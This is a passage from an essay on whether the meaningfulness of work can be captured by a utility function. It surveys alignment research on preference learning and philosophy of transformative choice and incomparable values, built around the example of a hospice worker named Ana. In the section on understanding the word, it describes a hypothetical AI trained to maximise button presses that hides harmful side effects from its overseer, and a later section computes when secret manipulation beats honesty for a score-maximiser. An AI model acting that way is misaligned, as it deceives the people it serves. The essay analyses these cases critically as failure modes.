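Many readers disliked this idea because people believe many false things. But Demski wants the AI to learn from evidence in the way Ana would endorse on reflection, rather than copy her current opinions. If she would accept the figures on nurses once she had seen them, the system will accept them too and arrive at one half. If she has good reason to think she is unlike most nurses, it will stay closer to six in seven. She may even trust its judgement of what is meaningful to her over her own, much as a patient can trust a psychiatrist to judge how depressed he is.

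In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, asked how the system could do better than Ana if it shares her beliefs and she already chooses about as well as those beliefs allow. Kosoy answered that the system can observe and do things that Ana can't, including running large computations.

She also thought that Wentworth had left out the fact that people learn. In her model, a person starts with a rough picture of the world, and a function *r* assigns a reward to each state in it. Every more detailed hypothesis comes with a translation, *ι*, from its own states into the rough picture, so the reward for a detailed state *s* is *r*(*ι*(*s*)). Ana's rough picture might contain only meaningful days and other days. One hypothesis could translate a certain kind of brain activity as "meaningful", and another could translate a certain place in the story of her life that way.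 The system can be uncertain which hypothesis is true and still have a definite goal. However, the rough picture never changes, so Ana, in this model, could never decide that "meaningful" had been a muddled category.

### Rewards that nobody perceives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after each action and learns which actions earn more. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers programs that never perceive the reward but can estimate it by an experiment, which may require substantial resources. Its human example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa, but usually can't see the result. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) later studied a similar case, in which the program may need to ask a human to supervise it before it can see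 a reward.

Kosoy first shows that if two hypotheses recommend opposite actions, and everything a program observes is the same under both, the program can never learn which action is right. Suppose a program has to fill 20 of Ana's shifts with either ward work or gardening. Only one of them feels meaningful to her, and the program treats the two as equally likely. If the difference never shows in anything she says or does, the expected number of meaningful shifts is ten, whatever the program chooses. If it can use one shift for a long interview that settles the question, it can make the other 19 meaningful.

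Kosoy therefore allows only rewards that depend on differences some experiment could detect, at least statistically. This rules out, for example, caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence has no observable effects. She also requires that if a state can't be told apart from a coin toss between two others, its reward is the average of theirs. She proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives, on average, the correct reward for the state in which it began.

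That last qualification matters because experiments can disturb what they measure. Kosoy imagines a machine making paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at the metal, but opening the shutter also sets the machinery moving and ruins the metal's shape, so it has to work mostly without looking. Similarly, asking Ana to rate an hour while she is holding a dying patient's hand might spoil the experience she is rating.

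This describes a designer's situation well and gives a clear condition for felt meaning to be learnable, which is that the feeling must make a difference an experiment could detect. But the theorem can't show that an experiment measures the feeling. If a designer defines the reward by Ana's answers in an interview, the interview will estimate the reward correctly even if her answers are wrong about her experience. Kosoy's guarantee about how quickly the program learns also assumes that every mistake can be reversed, which fails here because Ana can't get the year back.

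### Armstrong's synthesis

Wentworth and Kosoy both treat the person as already having a utility function, which the machine has to find. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the machine would have to build one. He explains his plan in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

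Armstrong had helped to prove that nobody can infer what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational they are. Perhaps Ana stays at the hospice because she loves it and is good at getting what she wants, or because she hates it and is extremely bad at getting what she wants. Both explanations can fit everything she does.

To get round this, Armstrong looks for preferences in the small mental models that people use when they think. Someone going to a film might prefer to bring a friend. His mental model contains the film, himself and the friend, and hardly anything else makes a difference to it. Armstrong calls a preference within such a model a partial preference. People can lie about these preferences or fail to act on them, but he treats what someone pictures as better at that moment as what they want.

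The system then combines the pieces, and by default it adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. It treats preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only what is true, as more fragile, and combines them so that the person doesn't lose too much of any one. Ana's wish for meaningful work seems to be of this second kind. Suppose one plan for her life scores 10 for meaning, 10 for honesty and 1 for friendship, and another scores 6 for each. Adding the scores puts the first plan ahead, 21 to 18. Multiplying them, which is one way to protect the weakest score, puts the second ahead, 216 to 100.

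Ana can override the defaults through her preferences about her preferences, for instance by wishing she cared less about comfort. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory preferences. He wants the procedure to produce a utility function because he thinks anything less consistent would drift over time and lose value needlessly.

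Armstrong worries less about contradictions in people's preferences than about gaps in them. When an elected leader starts to behave like a tyrant, people may not know whether to resist him or wait for the next election. They have never considered such a case, so they have no partial preference about it for a machine to find. Ana would be in the same position if someone offered her a job training robots to sit with the dying. Armstrong advises avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories break down. He later worked on how an AI should extend a concept to new cases, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One example is deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

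The most serious objection for a goal like meaningfulness came from a reader of the plan who valued positive conscious experiences but could not tell whether a given physical system was having one. The reader asked how a machine could extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the system connects people's mental symbols to the world, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

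The result might also only partly reflect Ana's own judgement. Where she has no view about how to combine her preferences, the function uses the designer's defaults, and as the two plans show, the choice between adding and multiplying can reverse the answer. Armstrong expected that people told by a machine what they truly prefer would often insist that they prefer something slightly different. On this view of meaningfulness, the machine seems to have no grounds for overruling them.

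### Understanding the word

In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader suggested that it would be easier for people to just tell an advanced AI what they want, since it will probably know very well what they mean by their words.

Wentworth answered that an AI can know what he means without doing it. Suppose its designers have trained it to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press the button if it designs a fusion power generator for him. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still give him a design with side effects he won't notice until he has pressed the button.

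The reader replied that this was a separate problem, about motivation. Someone could talk to an alien about happiness until they both meant the same thing by it, and the alien might still not care whether anyone was happy. Wentworth agreed that getting a machine to follow a specification was a further task. But he thought that even if the AI's model contained a variable for happiness, people would have to find some way to pick out that variable before they could train the AI to care about it.

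Language models have become much better at following requests since Wentworth wrote, and a later reader thought they had largely settled the matter. The reader's example was a request to pass the butter, which a model can interpret correctly and carry out without first trying to turn the universe into a computer. That is a fair point, but a plan for a meaningful year is harder to check than a delivery of butter. A model trained on how millions of people use the word "meaningful" may also not have learned how Ana uses it. Finding out would require asking her, preferably with a better question than "Is your work meaningful?"

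### Edelman's interviews

Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, proposed better questions because he wanted an alternative to treating people's choices as proof of what benefits them. People sometimes choose things because someone has misled them, because they need a car to get to work, or because the neighbours have one. But choices also have advantages as evidence, because they are detailed, reflect trade-offs people actually make, cover every part of life, and don't require people to be introspective or eloquent.

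Edelman starts with what people decide to look for before they choose between options. When he says something witty to his colleagues, he has chosen that remark over a slightly worse one, but he had those options because he had already decided to look for witty things to say. He calls such a decision an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about him than the remark does. These policies compete because nobody can attend to everything, so someone who is always looking for a joke will miss other things.

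An interviewer can check whether someone really has a policy. A person who says she tries to be vulnerable with friends should be able to describe recent opportunities that she took and others that she didn't. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving a stranger directions.

Only some policies are values, in his sense. A driver watches the road in order not to crash, and an employee speaks carefully because her boss fires people who don't. These policies are instrumental. Someone who decides to be more honest with friends may also notice benefits, such as unexpected help, but she comes to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is. Edelman calls that a constitutive judgement, and he counts the policies that result from such judgements as values. The interview separates the two kinds with several questions:

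- Do her reasons point to one result, such as keeping her job, or are they varied, with a sense that there are more to discover?
- If those reasons no longer applied, would she be glad to drop the policy and attend to something else?
- If a clone could do it for her, would she hand it over or keep it for herself?
- While she is doing it, does she keep checking whether it is working, or does it have her whole attention?

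Edelman says that the answers almost always agree, but he gives no data, and the appendix that was to contain a sample interview reads "to be done".

The questions work fairly well for Ana. She would happily let a clone argue about the invoice, but she wouldn't send one to sit with the dying patient. If she had spent those seven hours looking for the patient's son instead, she might want to do that herself, even though it was tedious. The two days would have the same moment-by-moment total, but Edelman's interview might distinguish them, because it covers what she was attending to and why.

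The clone question can also give wrong results. A gambler at a slot machine might refuse to let a clone play for him, and the game may have his whole attention. Edelman would presumably say that the gambler's reasons show the game isn't meaningful to him, but then the verdict depends mostly on his reasons, not on his refusal. Conversely, a tired nurse might gladly let a clone take a night shift that she thinks is part of being a good nurse.

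### Janet's job

Edelman's main example is Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com. She says that it is the only way to feed her children and that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. An economist who looked only at her choice would record that she prefers the job.

An interviewer would first check whether taking responsibility is one of Janet's values, and then ask how she searched. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, the interviewer would expect her to have considered a wide variety of them. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed her children, she probably considered a narrower range. In the first case, Edelman counts her decision as a meaningful choice, one that expresses her values. In the second, he thinks she really prefers a better situation, in which she could choose by her values.

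He would modify welfare calculations and recommender systems to count only meaningful choices as preferences, which would stop companies from getting credit for choices they had forced on people. But this is somewhat unfair to Janet. A poor person may have few options to consider however much she values responsibility, and feeding her children is a way of taking responsibility.

The rule also makes a utility function harder to build. Suppose Ana's choice of the hospice over the comfortable job expresses her values, but she would pick the comfortable job over the tedious one only because it is easier. If only the first choice counts, the system can rank the hospice first but can't rank the other two. Her preferences are no longer complete, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply, and the system can no longer assign the comfortable year a utility of 0.6. The interview doesn't supply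 a replacement, because it can establish only whether a choice was meaningful, not how meaningful it was.

Edelman admits that information about values demands more introspection and eloquence than information about choices, and is "much harder to verify". Ana's employer can see that she turned down £5,000 a year, but not what she was attending to when she did it. If her answers about her values began to affect her pay, she would soon learn which ones to give. Edelman hoped that researchers could infer values from other data, such as whether someone's purchases follow price or quality, rather than by interviewing whole populations.

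### From interviews to moral graphs

Three years later, Edelman tried something close to that with Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot summarised each person's value as a short list of things to attend to. Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether someone who moved from one to the other had become wiser. These judgements link the values into what they call a moral graph.

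Nearly nine in ten participants thought the resulting graph was fair. This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can answer Edelman's kind of question when a chatbot helps them put their answers into words. But the study was about how an AI should give advice, and people can approve of how advice is chosen even if the advice doesn't make anyone's life more meaningful.

Edelman has since moved further from utility functions. In 2021 he still wanted to give economists a better preference relation for their existing calculations. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which he wrote with a larger group, calls for aligning institutions as well as AI systems with what people value, and argues that preference orderings and utility functions don't reliably separate lasting values from other signals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that preferences don't capture the "thick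 semantic content" of human values, and that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values can't be compared. Ana's reasons for staying with a dying patient are an example of this content. A moral graph can preserve some of it, but someone would still have to turn the graph into numbers for a system that maximises a utility function.

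## The view that meaningfulness cannot be encoded even in principle

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could supply those numbers, however well they knew Ana. There are at least four separate arguments for this, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others. The arguments also concern different senses of "encode". For example, showing that Ana can't work out a number in advance is different from showing that the number doesn't exist.

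### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

Suppose Ana has never spent time with anyone who was dying. She imagines a year in the hospice and tries to decide how much it would be worth to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul would say that she can't do this rationally. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, discusses the decision to have a first child, which people often approach by asking whether a baby would make their lives more meaningful. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

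1. To choose rationally by expected utility, a person must be able to give each relevant outcome at least an approximate value.
2. If she is choosing by what her life would be like, the value of an outcome depends on what it is like to live through it.
3. Some experiences are so new to a person that she can't know what they are like until she has them.
4. So she can't rationally give those experiences a value beforehand, and she can't rationally choose in this way.

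The third step relies on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Until then, she can't tell whether red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is one example, although it rarely changes anyone's life. Paul thinks having a first child is another, because looking after a niece is too different to show anyone what it will be like.

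Paul accepts that a guess may turn out to be right. Ana could guess that the hospice year would be worth 8 and later agree that it was, but the guess would still have been irrational because she had no evidence for it. A more cautious rule, such as maximin, wouldn't help her either. Maximin tells people to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner who has eaten good and bad seafood can use it to choose steak over an unusual fish dish. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possibilities, but she doesn't know how intense either would be, so she doesn't know how bad the worst outcome is.

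### Averaging over the utilities one might have

The best-known reply is that decision theory was designed to handle uncertainty, and that uncertainty about one's own utilities is no different from uncertainty about the weather. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample in which 70% of people assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. A reader with no other evidence could reasonably be 70% confident that they would assign it a high utility too.

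Ana could use a similar survey of hospice nurses. Suppose it gives her a 0.7 chance of a high utility, 8, and a 0.3 chance of a low one, −5, while staying in her present job is worth 3. The hospice job then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−5) = 4.1, which is more than 3, so she should take it. Other nurses can't tell her what the year would feel like, but the formula uses only how much they valued it, which they can report.

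The average can also differ from the majority's view. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, supposes that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. The average is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8, although 70% of the parents give parenthood a positive value.

Other philosophers think people know more beforehand than Paul allows. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that resemblances to familiar experiences can give us partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to assign probabilities to how desirable we would find it. Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees, so some versions of the argument may use "know" in two senses. Perhaps nobody can fully know what an experience is like without having it, but a person may need only a rough idea to judge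 its value. This seems right for the hospice. Mary has never seen any colour, but Ana has been tired, has grieved, and has had serious conversations with people she barely knew.

Paul responds in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* by appealing to authenticity. She allows that Ana could form probabilities from other people's reports, as Pettigrew explains, but thinks a decision made this way wouldn't really be Ana's own. In her view, people who leave their own perspective out of such choices would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

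Pettigrew answers that following the majority is different from using other people as evidence about oneself. If Ana learned that the nurses in the survey disagreed with her about everything else in life, she would stop relying on their answers, whereas a conformist would have no reason to. This answers the charge of conformity well. Choosing a life because of an average may still be unsatisfactory when you can't imagine what that life would be like, but that would be a fault in how Ana made the decision, and it wouldn't show that her goal has no utility function.

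### When the year changes what Ana values

The hospice might also change what Ana wants. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. She calls the problem "doubly serious" for this reason, as quoted in a review of her book *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ana doesn't know what the year will be like, so she doesn't know how it will change her preferences.

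Suppose, for simplicity, that she does know. She now gives the hospice year a 4 and the comfortable year a 6. If she took the hospice job, she would come to give the hospice year a 9 and the comfortable year a 2. The comfortable job wouldn't change her ratings. She would therefore choose the comfortable job now, but if she took the hospice job, she would later be glad she had.

Pettigrew suggests taking a weighted sum of a person's utilities at different times. If Ana gives her later self a weight of *w* and her present self 1 − *w*, the hospice year is worth 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*. The comfortable year is still worth 6, so she should choose the hospice if *w* is more than 0.4.

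He admits that this only makes the difficult question precise, because someone still has to choose the weights. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing may reasonably give her future views little weight when she votes now. But it would be parochial of Ana to ignore her later values just because they differ from her present ones. She could consult her preferences about which values to have, but the hospice might change those too.

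The weighted sum also compares Ana's present utilities with her later ones, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides no more basis for this than for comparing two people's utilities. If we double all her later utilities, which the theorem allows, the hospice year is worth 4 + 14*w* and Ana should choose it when *w* is more than about 0.14. We need a further assumption to put her utilities before and after the change on a common scale.

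*The value of risk in transformative experience* raises another objection. Someone deciding whether to transform herself risks regret, or becoming a person she now considers morally objectionable. The paper argues that such risks contribute to the value of the choice, and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern method can't measure their contribution accurately because it measures utility over sure outcomes. For instance, Ana might think that gambling with her character is bad even if she is content with every possible outcome.

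These difficulties are real for anyone who has to decide, but they don't show that a utility function is impossible. Pettigrew points out that Paul's argument mainly applies to one interpretation of decision theory, on which utilities are real psychological quantities that explain preferences, and a rational person chooses by calculating with them. On a second interpretation, a person is rational if she makes the right choice, even if she didn't calculate. She might take an umbrella when that maximises her expected utility, but only because she always copies Mary Poppins. On a third, her preferences come first and the utility function just describes them, so if Ana prefers the hospice, the function can reflect that even though she has no idea what the year will be like.

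So Paul's argument is only about whether Ana can evaluate the function before the experience. To show that nobody could represent Ana's goal by numbers, Paul would have to show that the value of the hospice year isn't settled until Ana has lived through it. Paul argues only that Ana can't know the value beforehand. Paul also allows that Ana could rationally choose the hospice because she strongly wants a new experience, but then the number would measure her curiosity rather than how meaningful the year would be.

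### A bonus that doesn't settle the choice

Now suppose Ana has worked in both a hospice and a school and knows what each is like. She finds both meaningful, in very different ways, and has no preference between them. The school then offers her an extra £500 a year. The following argument, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument, is about whether she was indifferent:

1. Ana doesn't prefer the hospice to the school, or the school to the hospice.
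2. She prefers the school with the extra £500 to the school without it.
3. If she were indifferent between the hospice and the school, she would therefore prefer the school with the extra £500 to the hospice.
4. She doesn't. The extra money leaves her as undecided as before.
5. So she has no preference between the two jobs and isn't indifferent either. Her preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

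The last step follows because a utility function gives every option a number. If the hospice and the school have different numbers, Ana prefers the one with the higher number. If both have 0.8, the school with the bonus must have more than 0.8, so Ana prefers it to the hospice.

Joseph Raz used this test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and concluded that some options are incomparable. He also thought that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so someone willing to sell a friendship doesn't really have one. Meaningful work can't be quite like this, because many people accept lower pay for more meaningful jobs without finding the trade improper. If it were, asking Ana how much money would make her leave the hospice would be a bad way to measure what her work means to her.

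In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) agrees that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good, but thinks people can still compare them. She says they are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two jobs are on a par if each is better in some respects, they are very different in kind, and they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

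Chang uses an example about tea to answer the simpler explanation that Ana doesn't know which job is better. Someone tastes a green jasmine and a rooibos and judges that neither tastes better to her. If one of them then becomes slightly tastier, she may still judge that neither is better. She has no further facts to discover, since she is the authority on how they taste to her at that moment. Ana has the same kind of authority over how meaningful her work feels.

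The argument isn't decisive, because Ana's sense of her own experience may be imprecise, like kitchen scales that round to the nearest ten grams and show the same weight for two slightly different bags. Chang could reply that the drinker can tell the improved tea is better than the original, but comparing two similar cups is easier than comparing jasmine with rooibos.

Another explanation is that "more meaningful" is vague, just as it can be unclear whether a vehicle counts as a bus. Chang objects that it is acceptable to settle vague cases by stipulation or by tossing a coin, but nobody thinks a court should toss a coin to decide which foster home would be better for a child. How to choose between the homes remains a substantive question even when neither is better.

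*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she would be at severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. The paper cites empirical work as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions can at best approximate what people want.

### Using more than one function

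A designer can keep this kind of indecision by giving Ana several utility functions. One might put more weight on caring for people and another on teaching them. Ana then prefers one option to another only if every function gives the first a higher number.

| | Function that favours care | Function that favours teaching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| School | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
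| School plus £500 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Comfortable job | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both functions rank the school with the bonus above the school without it, and both rank every other job above the comfortable one. They rank the hospice and the school differently, with or without the bonus, so Ana has no preference between them. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that such a set of functions exists for any preferences, even incomplete ones, that satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a suitably strong form of continuity.

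This is a good reply about representation, since the small-improvement argument shows at most that one function isn't enough. But a system that needs a single number for each option can't use the set of functions as it stands, and the obvious way to get one number loses the benefit of using a set. In the last column of the table, the hospice and the school are equal, so the £500 settles the choice.

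*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions alternatives that don't require a single number, such as keeping a separate score for each kind of value or giving each option an interval instead of a point. It also suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other where she can, and finally decides, even if some comparisons remain unresolved.

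Incomplete preferences can also lose a person money. Ana could give up the school job with the bonus for the hospice, and later give up the hospice for the school job without the bonus. Neither move goes against her preferences, but she ends up £500 a year worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. A system acting for her would then have to remember what she turned down as well as what is on offer now.

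It would also need a rule for acting when the functions disagree. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers this problem for systems whose decisions affect many people's lives. He starts from proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of certain attractive ethical principles, because together they lead in a circle. For instance, they might require B to be at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and A better than C.

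Eckersley suggests that the system could leave some comparisons open, and proves that it would have to leave open at least two. If it left open only the comparison between A and C, the other two would settle it, because C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to rankings, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. When options are incomparable, it could ask a person, search for something clearly better, choose at random or do nothing. Eckersley concedes that none of these is ideal.

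### Hard choices and commitment

Chang thinks that Ana's answer, if we asked her, would do more than supply information, because a person choosing between two options that are on a par can make one of them better for herself by committing to it. If Ana commits herself to the hospice, she has less reason to be tempted by later offers from schools. If she instead drifts into the job, choosing it for good reasons but without committing herself to it, a new offer from a school would be as hard to turn down as the first.

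Chang uses the example of a hiring committee to show how a machine could allow for this. The machine reports that Arun, who is very productive, is on a par with Bing, who is more creative and works better in a team. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine increases the weight of productivity by the smallest amount that puts Arun ahead, without changing its previous rankings. If the committee only pretends to commit, the machine will make mistakes about later candidates.

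According to Chang, even a perfect prediction can't replace the commitment. A machine might correctly predict that Ana would commit herself to the hospice if someone asked her, but until she does, the hospice isn't better for her. If this is right, a function written before a hard choice can't include the values that the choice will create. This claim is more radical than the claim that Ana's ranking is incomplete, because it implies that only her commitment could fill the gaps, not further learning by anyone.

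Someone who doesn't accept this can describe the same events more simply. Ana had no settled preference in January, she formed one in February, and the designer should update Ana's utility function in March. Chang allows that her design might be useful even if hard choices turn out to be cases of ignorance or vagueness, and she acknowledges that it would be very difficult to build.

### States that come only as by-products

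Some states seem to retreat from anyone who pursues them. John Stuart Mill wrote in his autobiography that the only happy people are those who have their minds fixed on something else: "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), wrote about states that are essentially by-products. Spontaneity is one, since someone who carefully plans to be spontaneous is following a plan. We can turn this into an argument against giving Ana a utility function for meaningfulness:

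1. To optimise a utility function, a person chooses each action because it will raise the number most.
2. Some states come about only when a person is pursuing something else for its own sake.
3. The sense that one's work is meaningful is one of these states.
4. So if Ana tries to maximise her own sense of meaning, she won't achieve it.

The third step needs more support than Mill gives it, because he was writing about happiness. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl similarly thought that happiness follows from dedication to a cause greater than oneself. He was roughly advising people to do something meaningful and let happiness follow, which doesn't imply that meaning must also be a by-product.

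The step is still plausible for much of Ana's work. If she holds a dying man's hand in order to feel that her life matters, her attention is on herself, and he may notice. But some people who look for meaningful jobs do find them. Perhaps Ana can choose to work at the hospice because she wants meaning, as long as that isn't her aim in each day's work.

Henry Sidgwick, who coined the phrase "paradox of hedonism", thought that someone who pursues pleasure sensibly has to put it out of sight to some extent, but he didn't think the pursuit was necessarily futile.

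The reply is that a utility function can rank outcomes without being anyone's motive. Suppose Ana could spend her year at the hospice either asking herself every evening how meaningful the day had been, or concentrating on her patients and not thinking about it. If the first would lead to a year worth 0.5 and the second to a year worth 0.8, the function ranks the second higher. There is no contradiction in this, even though she would hardly ever consult the function that year.

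As in the umbrella case, someone can do what maximises expected utility without doing it for that reason. A chess student might win more games by thinking about the position than by thinking about winning, but winning still has a utility function. The argument from by-products therefore applies only to optimisation by a person who keeps the goal in mind. It doesn't affect whether meaningfulness can be represented, specified or evaluated.

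Chang also argues that the goal we should give a machine may differ from the purpose for which we build it. Someone who wants to be happy should aim at good friendships, health and education, and a machine may need a similarly indirect goal. That goal may also differ from a person's, because the machine has different abilities. Most people need a ladder to change the bulb in a chandelier, for example, but Robert Wadlow, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall, could have reached it without one.

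### When someone else does the pursuing

In some ways, the problem is easier if another person does the optimising, just as Ana's friends can throw her a surprise party but she can't throw one for herself. If her manager wants her to find the work meaningful, he can give her fewer invoices and more time with patients. He can use the utility function to make these choices without it becoming Ana's motive, so she can think about her patients.

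This doesn't work if he simply passes the goal on to her. Telling Ana to find her work meaningful is like telling someone to be spontaneous. A weekly report on how much meaning she has experienced could also get in the way, by encouraging her to watch herself.

It also depends on what Ana would think if she knew what the manager was doing. Suppose he tells her that he has given her more time with patients because he thinks she will find it meaningful. This needn't make the time less meaningful, because the patients benefit from her company whatever his reasons were. But suppose he has secretly paid a patient to say she changed his life. If she finds out, the conversation will probably mean less to her than if it had never happened.

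A manager who only wanted to maximise Ana's score might still prefer secret payments to open changes. Suppose open changes lead to a year that scores 0.7, while secret payments lead to a year that scores 0.9 if she never finds out and 0.2 if she does. If the chance that she finds out is *q*, the payments have an expected score of 0.9 − 0.7*q*, which is higher than 0.7 whenever *q* is below 2/7, or about 29%. Being better at keeping secrets lowers *q* and so raises the expected score of the payments.

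So the reply holds when someone else pursues the goal, but having the right function isn't enough. The manager also has to care about what Ana cares about, including her patients and the truth about her effect on them. If his function contains only her sense of meaning, his only reason not to deceive her is the risk of being caught.

### More combinations than any computer could check

Perhaps the function would simply have to be too big. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a mathematically complete utility function for real situations is physically impossible. He uses this to argue that an AI with a single overriding goal, such as making paperclips, couldn't also be intelligent enough to take over the world. The argument about utility functions is as follows:

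1. How good an outcome is depends on a very large number of variables.
2. These variables interact, so nobody can score each one separately and add up the results.
3. A complete utility function must therefore evaluate every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.
4. No physically possible computer could evaluate them all.
5. So nobody can specify a complete utility function.

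Heylighen uses shopping as an example. A buyer might consider a product's price, safety, beauty and reliability, the effort of getting it, and whether she wants to support the seller. Even with a list of 24 such criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant the product was, or whether sustainability mattered three times as much as safety or only one and a half times.

Meaning has the same kind of complexity. Long hours might make Ana's year more meaningful if her colleagues share them and less meaningful if she works alone. Describing the year by 24 features, each either present or absent, gives 2²⁴ combinations, or about 17 million. With 300 features there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

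However, a function can be easy to write even when it covers a large number of combinations. The rule for adding two numbers covers infinitely many sums and fits on one line. A function can also allow for interactions without listing every combination. Suppose Ana's 24 features interact only in pairs. A designer then needs one number for each feature and one for each of the 276 pairs, or 300 numbers instead of 17 million. If some features interact in threes or fours, the designer will need more numbers, but still far fewer than one for every possible year.

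At least for chess, which is Heylighen's own example, the argument shows that perfect optimisation is infeasible, but not that the utility function can't be written. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider, too many for any computer to examine. But the utility function is very short, since it only scores the final result, and programs beat every human player without examining every sequence.

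*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a function that would be hard to evaluate. Someone might prefer road networks in which a salesman can visit every town without travelling more than a certain total distance. Checking whether a network qualifies might require solving a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that people have such preferences, because their time and brainpower are limited. The same reasoning applies to Ana. She can usually say within a few minutes whether a year was meaningful, so she can't be checking 10⁹⁰ combinations.

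An approximate function may also be enough for her decision. Her expected utility was about 0.86 for the hospice job and 0.6 for the comfortable one. Even if each number were wrong by 0.12, the hospice job would still rank higher.

Heylighen accepts that people and machines manage without considering every possibility. People use rules of thumb that have worked before. Language models learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and he thinks they absorb many human values in the process. By his count, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers to a question. A language model can assign a probability to any one of them without listing them all. He presents this as an alternative to a utility function, but it also weakens his argument against one, since a similar network could give each answer a score instead of a probability.

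Heylighen's better objection is that people's values change with the situation. A hungry person eats freely, then remembers an hour later that she wants to lose weight. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency helps people adapt, because competing values limit each other. A utility function can take the situation as an input, so such changes needn't rule one out. But someone would have to know which features of the situation matter, and Heylighen argues that most of our values are implicit, meaning we rely on them without being aware of them.

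That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to specify meaningfulness with a formula. It is less serious for a designer who trains a system on Ana's judgements of particular weeks, though the system would need enough examples, including some from weeks unlike any she has had so far.

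## Does meaningfulness lie wholly in experience?

A system trained on Ana's judgements will be only as good as those judgements. Whether she can misjudge how meaningful a week was, even when she knows exactly how it felt, depends on what meaningfulness is. If it is entirely a matter of how her life feels to her, her utility function needs only her experiences as inputs. If it depends on what she achieves, the function also needs facts about the world, some of which she may never learn.

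The permissive view can accept either answer, but anyone who wants to add up felt purpose over time needs meaningfulness to be an experience. People who rely on outward signs have to know what those signs indicate. A designer who defers to Ana has to decide whether she can be mistaken. Psychologists usually study meaning as an experience, whereas philosophers more often distinguish finding one's life meaningful from having a meaningful life.

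### A year that helps nobody

Suppose Ana spends a year at a hospice, reading to dying patients and holding their hands. They never respond, but she has heard that dying people can often still hear, and she finds the work deeply meaningful. In fact, these patients are too heavily sedated to hear or feel anything. Their families live abroad and never learn about her visits, and the visits benefit nobody else. Ana never finds out. Was her year meaningful?

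### Meaning as fulfilment

In 1970, the philosopher Richard Taylor gave the best-known argument that meaningfulness lies wholly in experience. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Taylor took this as a picture of a meaningless life. He then imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. The stone still rolls back down, but Sisyphus now spends eternity doing what he most wants, and Taylor thought this would give his life meaning. He also imagined Sisyphus building a beautiful temple with the stones, but thought finishing it would leave him bored.

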